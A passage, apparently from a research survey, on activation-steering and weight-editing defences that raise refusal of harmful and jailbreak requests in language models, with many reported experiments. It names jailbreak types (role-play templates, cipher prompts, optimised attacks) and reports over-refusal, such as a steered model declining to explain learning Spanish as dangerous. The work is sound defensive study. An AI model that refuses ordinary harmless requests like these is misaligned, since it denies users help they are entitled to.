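At high strength, nearly every direction pushed the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts towards 100%. With α = 100, Gemma-2-9B refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Ten directions gave similar results on Llama-3-8B at α = 2.5 and on Qwen-7B-Chat at α = 15. The exception was the direction from incomplete requests, which led Llama to refuse 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones, and Qwen 50% and 47%. Across all directions and models, the share of prompts handled correctly was between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% without steering, so strong steering brought no overall gain.

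Lower strengths worked better. The table shows rates averaged over the 11 directions on Gemma, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The averages and $d'$ were calculated from the published rates.

| α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% (89–97%) | 23% (20–29%) | 2.3 |
| 30 | 96% (91–99%) | 55% (38–82%) | 1.6 |
| 60 | 99% (94–100%) | 86% (47–100%) | 1.2 |
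| 100 | 100% (98–100%) | 97% (88–100%) | 0.8 |

Raising α from 10 to 30 added 2 refusals per 100 harmful prompts and 32 per 100 harmless ones. $d'$ stayed constant in the two-dimensional example but fell here, so strong steering seems to make the model worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, as well as moving a threshold. The last value of $d'$ is only rough, because small errors in the refusal rates change it a lot when both rates are near 100%.

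Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 50% in the unsteered model to 23% in the first row, even though the steering pushed towards refusal. Some difference between the runs is a more likely cause than the steering, so the two figures are hard to compare. The comparison between strengths is more reliable. However, half of the harmless prompts were ones that the model had already refused, so at moderate strengths over-refusal should be lower in ordinary use than in these results.

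The directions had different effects at moderate strength, although Joad and colleagues conclude that they all work like a single control knob. At α = 30, the four directions from incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests caused Gemma to refuse 38% to 40% of the harmless prompts and 91% to 96% of the harmful ones. The other seven caused it to refuse 56% to 82% of the harmless prompts and 95% to 99% of the harmful ones. The direction from unqualified advice caused the most over-refusal, at 82%, but at α = 10 it caused Gemma to refuse only 29% of the harmless prompts and still 94% of the harmful ones. Much of the difference between directions may therefore come from how far a given α moves the model along a shared trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

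### What the direction does to the wording

The choice of direction had a clearer effect on how the model refused. A judge model sorted Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason given. With the directions from humanising and unsupported requests, the reason was always the model's limited abilities. With the direction from incomplete requests, the reason in 76% of refusals was that the request was unclear. Most of the safety directions led to refusals on safety grounds, in up to 100% of cases. In one example, a model steered along the direction from unsupported requests declined to help steal from an old lady on the grounds that it was "just a text-based AI" and had no body.

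The pattern was weaker on Llama, where the most common reason it gave with the direction from humanising requests was safety, at 48%. When the direction from incomplete requests was added to Qwen, 60% of its replies to harmful prompts it had refused unaided no longer counted as refusals. Choosing the wrong direction can therefore weaken a model's existing refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova added a direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts to Gemma-2-9B's activations and tested how it changed the wording of refusals the model already gives, such as those to questions about its system prompt. Words such as "dangerous", "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random vectors of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. A direction computed from questions about the model had a much weaker effect on refusals of harmful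 requests. Each test used only 10 prompts, but the main effect also appeared in the 2B version of Gemma.

### Why different directions have similar effects

The two-dimensional example suggests an explanation. A second direction (0.5, 0.87) has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with (1, 0). Adding it with α = 2 moves the first coordinate by 1, as before, and the second by about 1.7. If the first coordinate determines whether the model refuses and the second affects what it writes, the two directions produce the same refusals in different words.

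Some of the shared part could come from how Joad and colleagues chose their data, since 10 of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one request that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. For example, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model has no way to know, and another for a real person's number, which the model should withhold for privacy.

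The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they were most alike. The differences emerged mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues describe refusal as a two-stage process in which the model first commits to refusing and later layers specify the reason. This fits the finding that steering directions can have the same effect on whether a model refuses but lead it to give different reasons.

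Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three steering vectors for the same layer. One was computed by subtracting averages, and the other two were fitted by gradient training that changed only the vector. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through nearly the same connections between attention heads and MLPs, with an overlap of around 90% or more. About a tenth of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

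### What steering acts on inside the model

An attention head's scores determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values determine what information it copies. A steering vector could change either. For example, it might make heads attend more to the harmful words in a prompt.

To find out, Cheng and colleagues ran each model twice for every token, first without steering to store the attention scores, and then with steering but using the stored scores. They did the same with the values, and in another test they removed the steering vector from the input to the MLPs. The table shows the share of 100 harmless requests that the models still answered when steered towards refusal. A low share means steering still worked.

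| Part shielded from steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention scores | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Attention values | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| MLPs' direct input | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Steering depended little on changing which words the attention heads attended to. Averaged over steering toward and away from refusal, freezing the attention scores reduced the effect by 8.8%, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%.

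Cheng and colleagues then worked out what the vector adds directly to each head's output. Apart from a rescaling, this contribution depends on the vector and the head's weights, not on the prompt. When translated into vocabulary, the contribution from one head in Gemma consistently favoured words close in meaning to "forbidden". The vector makes much the same contribution whatever the request contains, which helps explain why over-refusal is so hard to avoid with basic steering.

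All three models are small, and the experiments covered one steering layer in each. The experiments also give little detail about what the MLPs do, although removing the vector from the MLPs' input reduced the effect by 45%.

### How many directions refusal needs

If refusal depends on several directions, adding only one might miss part of it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 pairs of examples and added them together, each with its own strength. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if a single direction can both produce and suppress it, and adding more directions brings little improvement.

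Refusals that come from safety training met this standard on both models. Several ways of extracting the direction worked about equally well, which fits the other evidence that refusal has no unique direction.

To study refusals in general contexts, the researchers instructed a model to refuse or answer harmless questions and compared the two kinds of reply. Even five directions weren't enough to control these refusals reliably. On Llama, they didn't reliably suppress refusal, and on Qwen, suppressing it also made the text less coherent. Directions from safety refusals had little effect on refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything.

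One direction therefore appears to be enough for a defence that only needs to strengthen safety refusals. But the test of adding directions used 50 harmless questions and counted each coherent refusal as a success, so it did not measure how many directions a model needs to refuse the right requests. The result also comes from two fairly small models.

### Changing fewer coordinates

Jailbreak Antidote tries to limit the side effects of steering by changing only part of the activation. Instead of subtracting averages, it applies principal component analysis to the activations of harmful and harmless prompts together and takes the direction of greatest variation, $d$. A few coordinates of $d$ are large and most are close to zero. A mask $m$ keeps the largest ones and sets the rest to zero:

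$$h' = h + \alpha\,(d \odot m)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If $d$ were (0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1) and the mask kept a quarter of it, the method would add only (0.9, 0, 0, 0), multiplied by α. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so keeping 5% means changing about 205. The adjustment applies at the last token of the prompt, in several layers.

Shen and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, against ten kinds of jailbreak prompt. They report a better balance of safety and usefulness than with six other defences, including Self-Reminder and sample refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting 5% of the coordinates gave nearly the same balance as adjusting all of them. They computed the direction without jailbreak prompts, so the results don't depend on having seen the attacks in advance. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary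 instructions that can reveal a general loss of quality but contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that a higher α leads to more refusals of borderline requests.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the idea that much of a steering vector is unnecessary. They set about 85% of the coordinates to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and kept most of the effect. They chose which coordinates to keep by measuring how strongly each one influenced the output. Choosing by size alone, as Jailbreak Antidote does, worked until about 80% of the coordinates were set to zero, then became less effective than choosing by influence. Jailbreak Antidote goes further and keeps only 5%, but it also adjusts several layers, which may compensate.

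A sparse vector may disturb unrelated abilities less, but it is still the same for every request, so adding it can't separate the disguised harmful request in the two-dimensional example from the harmless one.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

Another way to make steering more precise is to use a sparse autoencoder to choose the direction to add by its meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and its meaning is often easier to identify than that of a single coordinate. The language model needs no further training, but training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and public ones exist for only some models and layers.

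Joad and colleagues cite earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who identified features in Phi-3 that steer refusal, and they tried the approach on their own 11 categories. For each feature $j$ they computed a score,

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused harmful}) - f_j(\text{answered harmless})$$

where $f_j$ is the share of prompts in a group that activate the feature. A feature that is active on 90% of the refused harmful prompts and 10% of the answered harmless ones scores 0.8. They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and added the result with a strength β.

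The trade-off was no better than before. Averaged over the 11 categories, Gemma refused 62% of the harmful prompts and 49% of the harmless ones at β = 10, 75% and 60% at β = 30, and 95% and 91% at β = 60. The best single result came from the features for inappropriate topics at β = 30, where Gemma refused 77% of the harmful prompts and 49% of the harmless ones. On Llama, the features for assistance with crimes made the trade-off much worse. At β = 1.2, the model refused 59% of the harmful prompts and 98% of the harmless ones. The autoencoder was trained on Llama 3.1, but the paper names Llama 3 as the steered model, and a mismatch could explain part of this result.

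The two approaches probably gave similar results because they used similar vectors. When Joad and colleagues rebuilt each refusal direction from the refusal-related features, the average cosine similarity to the original was between 0.85 and 0.97. The categories also shared most of their highest-scoring features, with nearly 900 appearing in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories.

Khindkar and Povarova raised 250 features directly by fixing them at their average values on harmful prompts. Gemma then refused 8 of 50 harmless questions. For instance, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish because this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Raising random features led to no refusals in 150 trials. Picking features associated with refusal evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal either.

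### How the example prompts affect steering

The direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from seven safety datasets, each computed from 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with answers. They counted a prompt as flipped if any tested steering strength changed the model's response from refusal to compliance or the reverse, then averaged the shares of prompts flipped each way.

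| Source of the prompts | Used to train Tülu-3-8B | Flipped on Tülu-3-8B | Flipped on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | No | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | Yes | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0% | 66.7% |

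Bodin and colleagues argue that the best vectors come from a model's own fine-tuning data. The table supports this only weakly. HH-RLHF did better than two of the three datasets that Tülu had trained on, and the CoCoNot rows used in its training did no better than the rows left out. WildGuardMix also came first on Llama, which has no known connection with any of these datasets. The choice of dataset does matter, with a gap of 26 points between the best and the worst on Tülu. But because the measure allows any strength and refusing harmless prompts raises the score, a high score shows that a vector is powerful, not that it makes a good defence.

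### How the original training affects steering

A vector that works on one model may fail on another because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues steered models that they had trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, or fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe.

The experiments compared adding the vector at two sets of five layers. Recognition layers are those where the refusal direction is largest relative to the activations, and execution layers are those where replacing the activations has the greatest effect on refusal. Steering at the recognition layers usually worked better. On Gemma-2-9B trained with reasoning, steering at α = 20 cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points at the recognition layers and 5.8 at the execution layers. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning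 of the same model, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. On Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning, they were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

Steering single attention heads was unreliable. It barely reduced attack success on the fine-tuned Gemma, probably because other heads compensated, and at α = 20 it made Llama repeat a single token or the question.

The effect on general ability depended mainly on the model family. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on 200 MMLU questions collapsed as the strength increased.

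| α | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

On Gemma, accuracy varied by only 2 to 4 points for each training method. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama uses some of the same MLPs for refusal and for recalling facts, whereas Gemma uses separate ones. Steering strength may also explain part of the difference. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, α = 2.5 was enough to make a similar Llama model refuse almost everything, while Gemma required α = 100. If the two teams' scales are comparable, Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama far harder than Gemma.

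Qwen3-8B was in between. Steering its execution layers left its MMLU accuracy fairly stable, but accuracy collapsed with steering at the recognition layers, where the vector had reduced attacks the most.

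## Steering only the requests that look harmful

Steering every request towards refusal doesn't always make a model refuse many more harmless ones. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) added a refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B during only the first few tokens of each reply. Refusals of adversarially worded harmful requests rose from 45.1% to 68.6%, while refusals of similarly worded harmless ones rose from 5.2% to 7.1%. But the model still failed to refuse nearly a third of the harmful requests, and steering strongly enough to make it refuse the rest usually makes it refuse harmless requests too.

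Conditional steering varies its strength by request, steering harmful requests strongly and harmless ones little or not at all. The software can switch steering on or off, calculate a strength for each request, or apply a fitted map whose output is near zero for activations from harmless requests.

### Switching steering on and off

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, uses a refusal vector $v$ and a condition vector $c$, which captures how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. In the version by Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the software compares the activation $h$ at one layer with its projection onto $c$:

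$$h' = h + f\big(\cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

The gate $f$ is 1 when the similarity between $h$ and $c$ is on one side of a threshold and 0 when it is on the other. Apart from a nonlinear adjustment, this similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. Harmful requests can have a higher or lower similarity than harmless ones, depending on the layer. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the software steered when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

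Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the direction of greatest variation. They then searched over layers, thresholds and whether to steer above or below the threshold, and kept the combination with the best F1 score. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering.

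| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For Hermes 2 Pro, these rates give a $d'$ of about 1.5 before steering and 2.9 after. The model therefore became better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless prompts came from the same collection of ordinary instructions as the examples used to build the condition vector, and the harmful prompts covered the same 45 categories.

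Operators can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This worked better for topics that differ clearly in meaning from the others.

Harm that appears only in the answer can't trigger CAST's steering, because the software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt (*C-ΔΘ*, 2026). Once triggered, steering stays on for the whole reply (*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, 2025), so a false alarm affects every word. In that paper's experiments on toxic text, CAST often didn't steer at all, especially on Gemma 2 2B, so raising the steering strength made little difference.

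Correctly detecting a harmful request doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate with CAST on three kinds of jailbreak prompt. When CAST detected a harmful request and applied the steering vector, the reply broke down into repetitive text, which the judge model counted as compliance. The 100% rate therefore overstates the harm, but the result shows that the detector and the steering vector need separate tests.

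*SafeSwitch* (2025) uses a small classifier as its gate. The classifier uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the coming text will be unsafe. Above a threshold, SafeSwitch replaces the matrix that turns the final vector into logits with a "refusal head", a version that makes refusals more likely. It keeps checking while the model writes, so it can respond to harm that becomes visible partway through an answer. But the method requires fitting both the classifier and the refusal head, and the head replaces part of the model's weights, so it is at best a borderline case of training-free defence.

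### A separate strength for each request

CAST gives every flagged request the same push, but some jailbreak prompts need a stronger one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found an almost linear relationship between a request's position along the refusal direction and the strength needed to produce a refusal. Their method measures the position $p_r$ and calculates the strength from it:

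$$p_r = (h - \mu)\cdot d_r, \qquad \alpha_r = w_r\,p_r + b_r$$

$\mu$ is the average activation of harmful requests that the model answers, and $d_r$ points from $\mu$ to the average activation of those it refuses. With an invented slope $w_r$ of −0.2 and offset $b_r$ of 0.1, a request at −1 gets a strength of 0.3 and one at −2 gets 0.5.

Harmless requests can also lie far from the refusal side, so this rule alone would steer them too. AdaSteer therefore also measures where a request lies along the direction from answered harmful requests to answered harmless ones, and uses this second measurement to set a push back towards answering. The vector for this push is a projection onto the refusal direction, so AdaSteer in effect steers along one direction, with a strength calculated from both measurements.

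Zhao, Guo and colleagues fitted the two lines on harmful requests that the model had answered and OR-Bench requests that it had wrongly refused. They then adjusted the lines on a small set of jailbreak prompts that didn't overlap with the test prompts. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven attacks, followed by the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model refused in full or in part. Both are calculated from the published success rates.

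| Model | No defence | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% / 5.6% | 37% / 5.0% | 8% / 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% / 5.0% | 58% / 4.4% | 8% / 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% / 13.8% | 66% / 18.1% | 14% / 7.2% |

On Llama and Gemma, AdaSteer reduced both harmful answers and false refusals, probably because the second push also corrects false refusals the model already made. On Qwen, it reduced harmful answers but increased false refusals. Answers to ordinary instructions stayed about as good as before, but the tests didn't include maths, which later proved to be a weak point.

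### A map that returns almost nothing for harmless requests

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2. Any fixed push that makes it refuse the harmful request (1.2, 2) also makes it refuse the harmless request (1.3, 0.5), because the harmless request has the higher first coordinate. A push that depends on the second coordinate can make the model refuse only the harmful request.

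The unit vector $n = (-0.36, 0.93)$ is perpendicular to the harmless request, so $n \cdot x$ is zero for that request and 1.43 for the harmful one. If $\hat r = (1, 0)$ is the refusal direction, the rule

$$x' = x + 0.70\,(n\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

moves the harmful request by 1 and the harmless one by 0. The table adds two harmless requests that played no part in choosing $n$.

| Request | Moves by | New first coordinate | Reply |
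|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (1.2, 2) | 1.00 | 2.20 | Refusal |
| Harmless, (1.3, 0.5) | 0 | 1.30 | Answer |
| Harmless, (1.3, 0.9) | 0.26 | 1.56 | Answer |
| Harmless, (1.3, 1.6) | 0.71 | 2.01 | Refusal |

The model answers the request at (1.3, 0.9) because it is similar enough to the original harmless example, but it wrongly refuses the last request, which is less similar.

#### Deriving the map

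*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to thousands of dimensions. It finds a matrix $\Delta$ and replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha\Delta h$. Let the columns of $H_b$ be the activations of harmless example requests, and those of $H_m$ the activations of harmful ones.

The first aim is to leave harmless requests alone, so $\Delta H_b = 0$. Every row of $\Delta$ must then be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The set of all vectors with this property is the (left) null space of $H_b$. Finding it directly is slow with many examples, but for any vector $x$,

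$$x^\top H_b H_b^\top x = \lVert H_b^\top x\rVert^2$$

This is zero only if $x$ is perpendicular to all the harmless activations. It is therefore enough to find the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ whose eigenvalues are zero, and the size of that matrix doesn't grow with the number of examples. If $\hat U$ holds those eigenvectors as columns, then

$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top, \qquad PH_b = 0$$

The matrix $P$ removes the part of an activation that lies in directions used by the harmless examples, so $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ meets the constraint for any $\tilde\Delta$. In practice, harmless activations also have small components in the remaining directions. Sheng and colleagues typically treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so harmless requests are still steered slightly.

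The second aim is to move harmful requests by the refusal vector $r$. This means $\tilde\Delta P H_m$ should be close to $R$, a matrix in which every column is $r$. An exact solution is unlikely to exist for thousands of examples, so AlphaSteer minimises

$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large maps, which might fit the examples too closely. Writing $X = PH_m$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

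$$\tilde\Delta\,(XX^\top + \gamma PP^\top) = RX^\top, \qquad \tilde\Delta = RX^\top (XX^\top + \gamma PP^\top)^{+}$$

where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists when a matrix has none. In the two-dimensional example, $P = nn^\top$. With one harmful request and no penalty, the regression must turn 1.43 into a movement of 1, so the factor is 1/1.43, or 0.70.

Because all columns of $R$ are the same, the solution has the form $\Delta = r w^\top$ for some vector $w$, and the push is $\alpha(w\cdot h)\,r$. AlphaSteer steers along the ordinary refusal direction, and a linear detector sets the strength. In each steered layer, it fits one number per coordinate, or 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fitting took 90 seconds and no gradient training, while fine-tuning the model to refuse, on the same amount of data, took 20 minutes.

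#### Safety and usefulness

Each cell in the table gives the average success rate of seven attacks, the share of safe XSTest prompts not fully answered, and accuracy on 100 GSM8K maths problems. The first two are calculated from the published success rates.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% / 8% / 81% | 79% / 3% / 96% | 75% / 18% / 79% |
| Refusal vector for every request | 0% / 96% / 65% | 0% / 28% / 1% | 1% / 94% / 0% |
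| CAST | 17% / 10% / 0% | 33% / 6% / 0% | 27% / 24% / 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 7% / 9% / 84% | 3% / 4% / 95% | 2% / 21% / 79% |

AlphaSteer gave most of the protection of uniform steering with almost none of the damage. On open-ended instructions, a judge preferred its answers over those of the undefended model 48% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

CAST's zero scores in maths come from its gate. On Llama, most maths problems had similarity scores in the range that triggers refusal. CAST's result on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, hardly changed, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

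CAST's protection also varies between teams. On Gemma, one role-play template succeeded against CAST 92% of the time in the AdaSteer experiments and 9% of the time in Sheng and colleagues' experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team chose the gate and the steering strength, so both teams' comparisons with CAST are less reliable.

The choice of judge affects the results too. GPT-4o counted any reply without a clear refusal as a successful attack, including replies to prompts written in cipher. Llama Guard 3 counted none of the cipher replies as harmful, even without a defence. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, AlphaSteer reduced average attack success on Llama from 29% to under 1%, a smaller drop than with GPT-4o.

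Treating a larger share of directions as unused makes the model safer but less useful. On Llama, treating 10% as unused left attack success at 18% and the average usefulness score at 67.4, about the same as without a defence. Treating 99% as unused cut attack success to 1% but reduced the usefulness score to 42.1. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the regression with a more flexible map, a small neural network, protection was similar but the usefulness score fell from 67.3 to 56.1, probably because the network overfitted.

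### Correcting false refusals and improving replies

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) reduces false refusals by steering harmless requests away from refusal, and it steers harmful ones towards refusal. To tell them apart, it adds a word such as "Sure" after the request and compares the resulting change in activation with the average change for known harmful requests.

On four Llama 2 and Vicuna models from 2023, SCANS reduced the average false refusal rate from 32.5% to 7.8% on XSTest and from 28.1% to 1.7% on OKTest. The reported reductions of 24.7% and 26.3% are in percentage points, and the relative reductions are about 76% and 94%. SCANS can also misclassify a harmful request as harmless and steer the model towards answering it. Llama 2 7B refused all the unsafe XSTest prompts without SCANS and 93.5% with it.

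SafeSteer aims to produce safe answers instead of refusals. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) compute a separate vector for each category of harm by subtracting average attention activations on unsafe text from those on safe text. In one example, the model responded to a request for insults about someone pale by suggesting that the user ask whether the person was feeling well.

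With steering at the best layer for each category, Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies to prompts about terrorism and organised crime fell from 85.3% to 3.3%. Helpfulness rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.60 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, but coherence fell from 2.53 to 1.99. On Llama 2 7B, unsafe replies in the same category fell less, from 82.7% to 48%. The tests matched each vector to prompts from its own category, so a public service would also need a way to identify each prompt's category.

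ALTSTEER, published in August 2026, keeps the refusal but adds a constructive alternative. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, compute an alternative vector by comparing refusals that explain themselves and suggest something safe with refusals that do neither. They remove the part of this vector that lies along the refusal direction, then change both strengths as the reply grows. At token $i$, with $T = 512$,

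$$\alpha_{\mathrm{ref}}(i) = \alpha_{\mathrm{ref}}(0)\Big(1-\sqrt{i/T}\Big), \qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{alt}}(i) = \alpha_{\mathrm{alt}}(0)\Big(1+\sqrt{i/T}\Big)$$

On Llama-3.1-8B the strengths start at 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. By token 128 they are 0.75 and 1.5.

The share of Llama's replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those replies with unsafe content also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. About 13% of all replies to harmful requests therefore combined an alternative with unsafe content, up from 2%. Steering with the alternative vector alone was worse, with unsafe content in 24.9% of the replies that offered an alternative. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives about 90% of the time and gained almost nothing.

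ALTSTEER doesn't make the model refuse more often. Llama's refusal rates stayed the same or fell by about a percentage point. The gate opens when the activation already points towards refusal on average across the layers, so persona prompts, which can suppress the refusal direction, might not open it at all. SafeSteer has a different problem with aligned models. When Kwon and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies with alternatives rose by only about two percentage points on three of four harmful test sets, because the model mostly kept refusing.

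### When the detector is wrong

None of these methods fine-tunes the whole model, but they differ in how much they compute, fit or choose from examples.

| Method | Computed directly from activations | Fitted or chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Refusal and condition vectors | Gate layer, threshold, direction of comparison; steering strength and layers |
| SafeSwitch | None | Classifier and refusal head; threshold |
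| AdaSteer | Two directions | Slope and offset for each of two strengths |
| AlphaSteer | Refusal vector and unused directions | Regression weights in each steered layer; strength and layers |
| SCANS | Refusal vector and reference change for harmful requests | Threshold and strength |
| SafeSteer | One vector per category | Layer and strength |
| ALTSTEER | Refusal and alternative vectors | Two starting strengths and a layer; the gate's threshold is fixed at zero |

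A search can be as sensitive to its data as a regression. *PatchBench* (2026), for example, set CAST's gate by its F1 score on harmful and harmless validation prompts. If those prompts include no maths, the search does not penalise a threshold for flagging maths problems as harmful.

All the methods that choose which requests to steer share this weakness, because they steer wrongly when the detector is wrong. AISA, the decoding method that scores each request with probes, has it too. Kwon and colleagues tested four methods on harmless requests. Each cell gives the share of safe XSTest prompts not fully answered, then GSM8K accuracy.

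| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% / 74.6% | 3.2% / 82.9% |
| CAST | 12.4% / 0.4% | 6.8% / 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 5.6% / 71.8% | 9.6% / 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 21.2% / 73.8% | 25.6% / 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 6.4% / 74.3% | 4.8% / 83.2% |

CAST failed the maths test again, with a different gate setting. AdaSteer worked well on Llama, but Qwen could solve hardly any maths problems with it. SafeSwitch preserved maths ability but made the model refuse many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A defence can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so operators need to run both, and also to test on samples of the requests their own users send.

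ALTSTEER did best here partly because its gate misses a larger share of harmful requests. The version averaged across layers opened for 76.5% of harmful requests on Llama, and 95.9% of the requests that opened it were harmful. A gate reading only the last layer opened for 88.8% of harmful requests, but only 86.6% of the requests that opened it were harmful. Missing a harmful request matters less for ALTSTEER than for a method meant to stop jailbreak prompts, because ALTSTEER mainly improves refusals the model would give anyway.

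In the same experiments, AdaSteer also lowered Qwen's refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of plain harmful requests, from 95% to 71%. A method that can push a model towards answering can weaken existing refusals if it misclassifies a request.

#### Unusual harmless requests

AlphaSteer's harmless examples included 900 maths problems, so its good maths results might have depended on them. Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths problems and fitted the map again. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% on Llama and fell by 4 points on Qwen and 1 point on Gemma. The remaining examples still covered most of the directions that maths activations use. On average, the space they covered contained 92% of a maths activation's squared length, compared with 97% when the examples included maths.

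The total number of examples mattered more. Reducing it from about 14,000 to 3,000 lowered Llama's average usefulness score from 67.3 to 52.9. With 1,000 examples, AlphaSteer blocked 99.7% of attacks, but usefulness fell further. With fewer harmless examples, the map treats more directions as unused and starts to behave like uniform steering.

#### Unseen attacks

The data used to fit AlphaSteer included neither the seven attacks in the main comparison nor the harmful questions behind them. It did include 1,000 jailbreak prompts of other kinds, so the method had examples of disguised requests to learn from.

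In further tests on Llama, refusal rates could depend heavily on steering strength. Against three attacks that scramble characters or words, the model refused between 0% and 15% of the prompts at α = 0.4 and between 84% and 100% at α = 0.5, the default. Plain harmful requests needed much less steering, so an operator who tuned the strength on them could choose a value too low for disguised ones.

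Sheng and colleagues also tested an attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. It succeeded 4.5% of the time against AlphaSteer, compared with 20.5% against uniform steering and 42.5% with no defence. This was a single attack with 200 optimisation steps, and a longer or different one might succeed more often. None of the AlphaSteer experiments used a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

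## Editing weights and reweighting components

Conditional steering needs software that can read and change activations while the model runs. Weight editing avoids this because the operator changes the weights once and saves the result, which runs in the same programs and at the same speed as the original. However, the edited weights process every request, so the operator cannot apply the edit to some requests and not others.

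### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, present Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. It starts from an ordinary refusal direction $\hat s$, with length 1, computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. ROSI then edits every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, including the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer:

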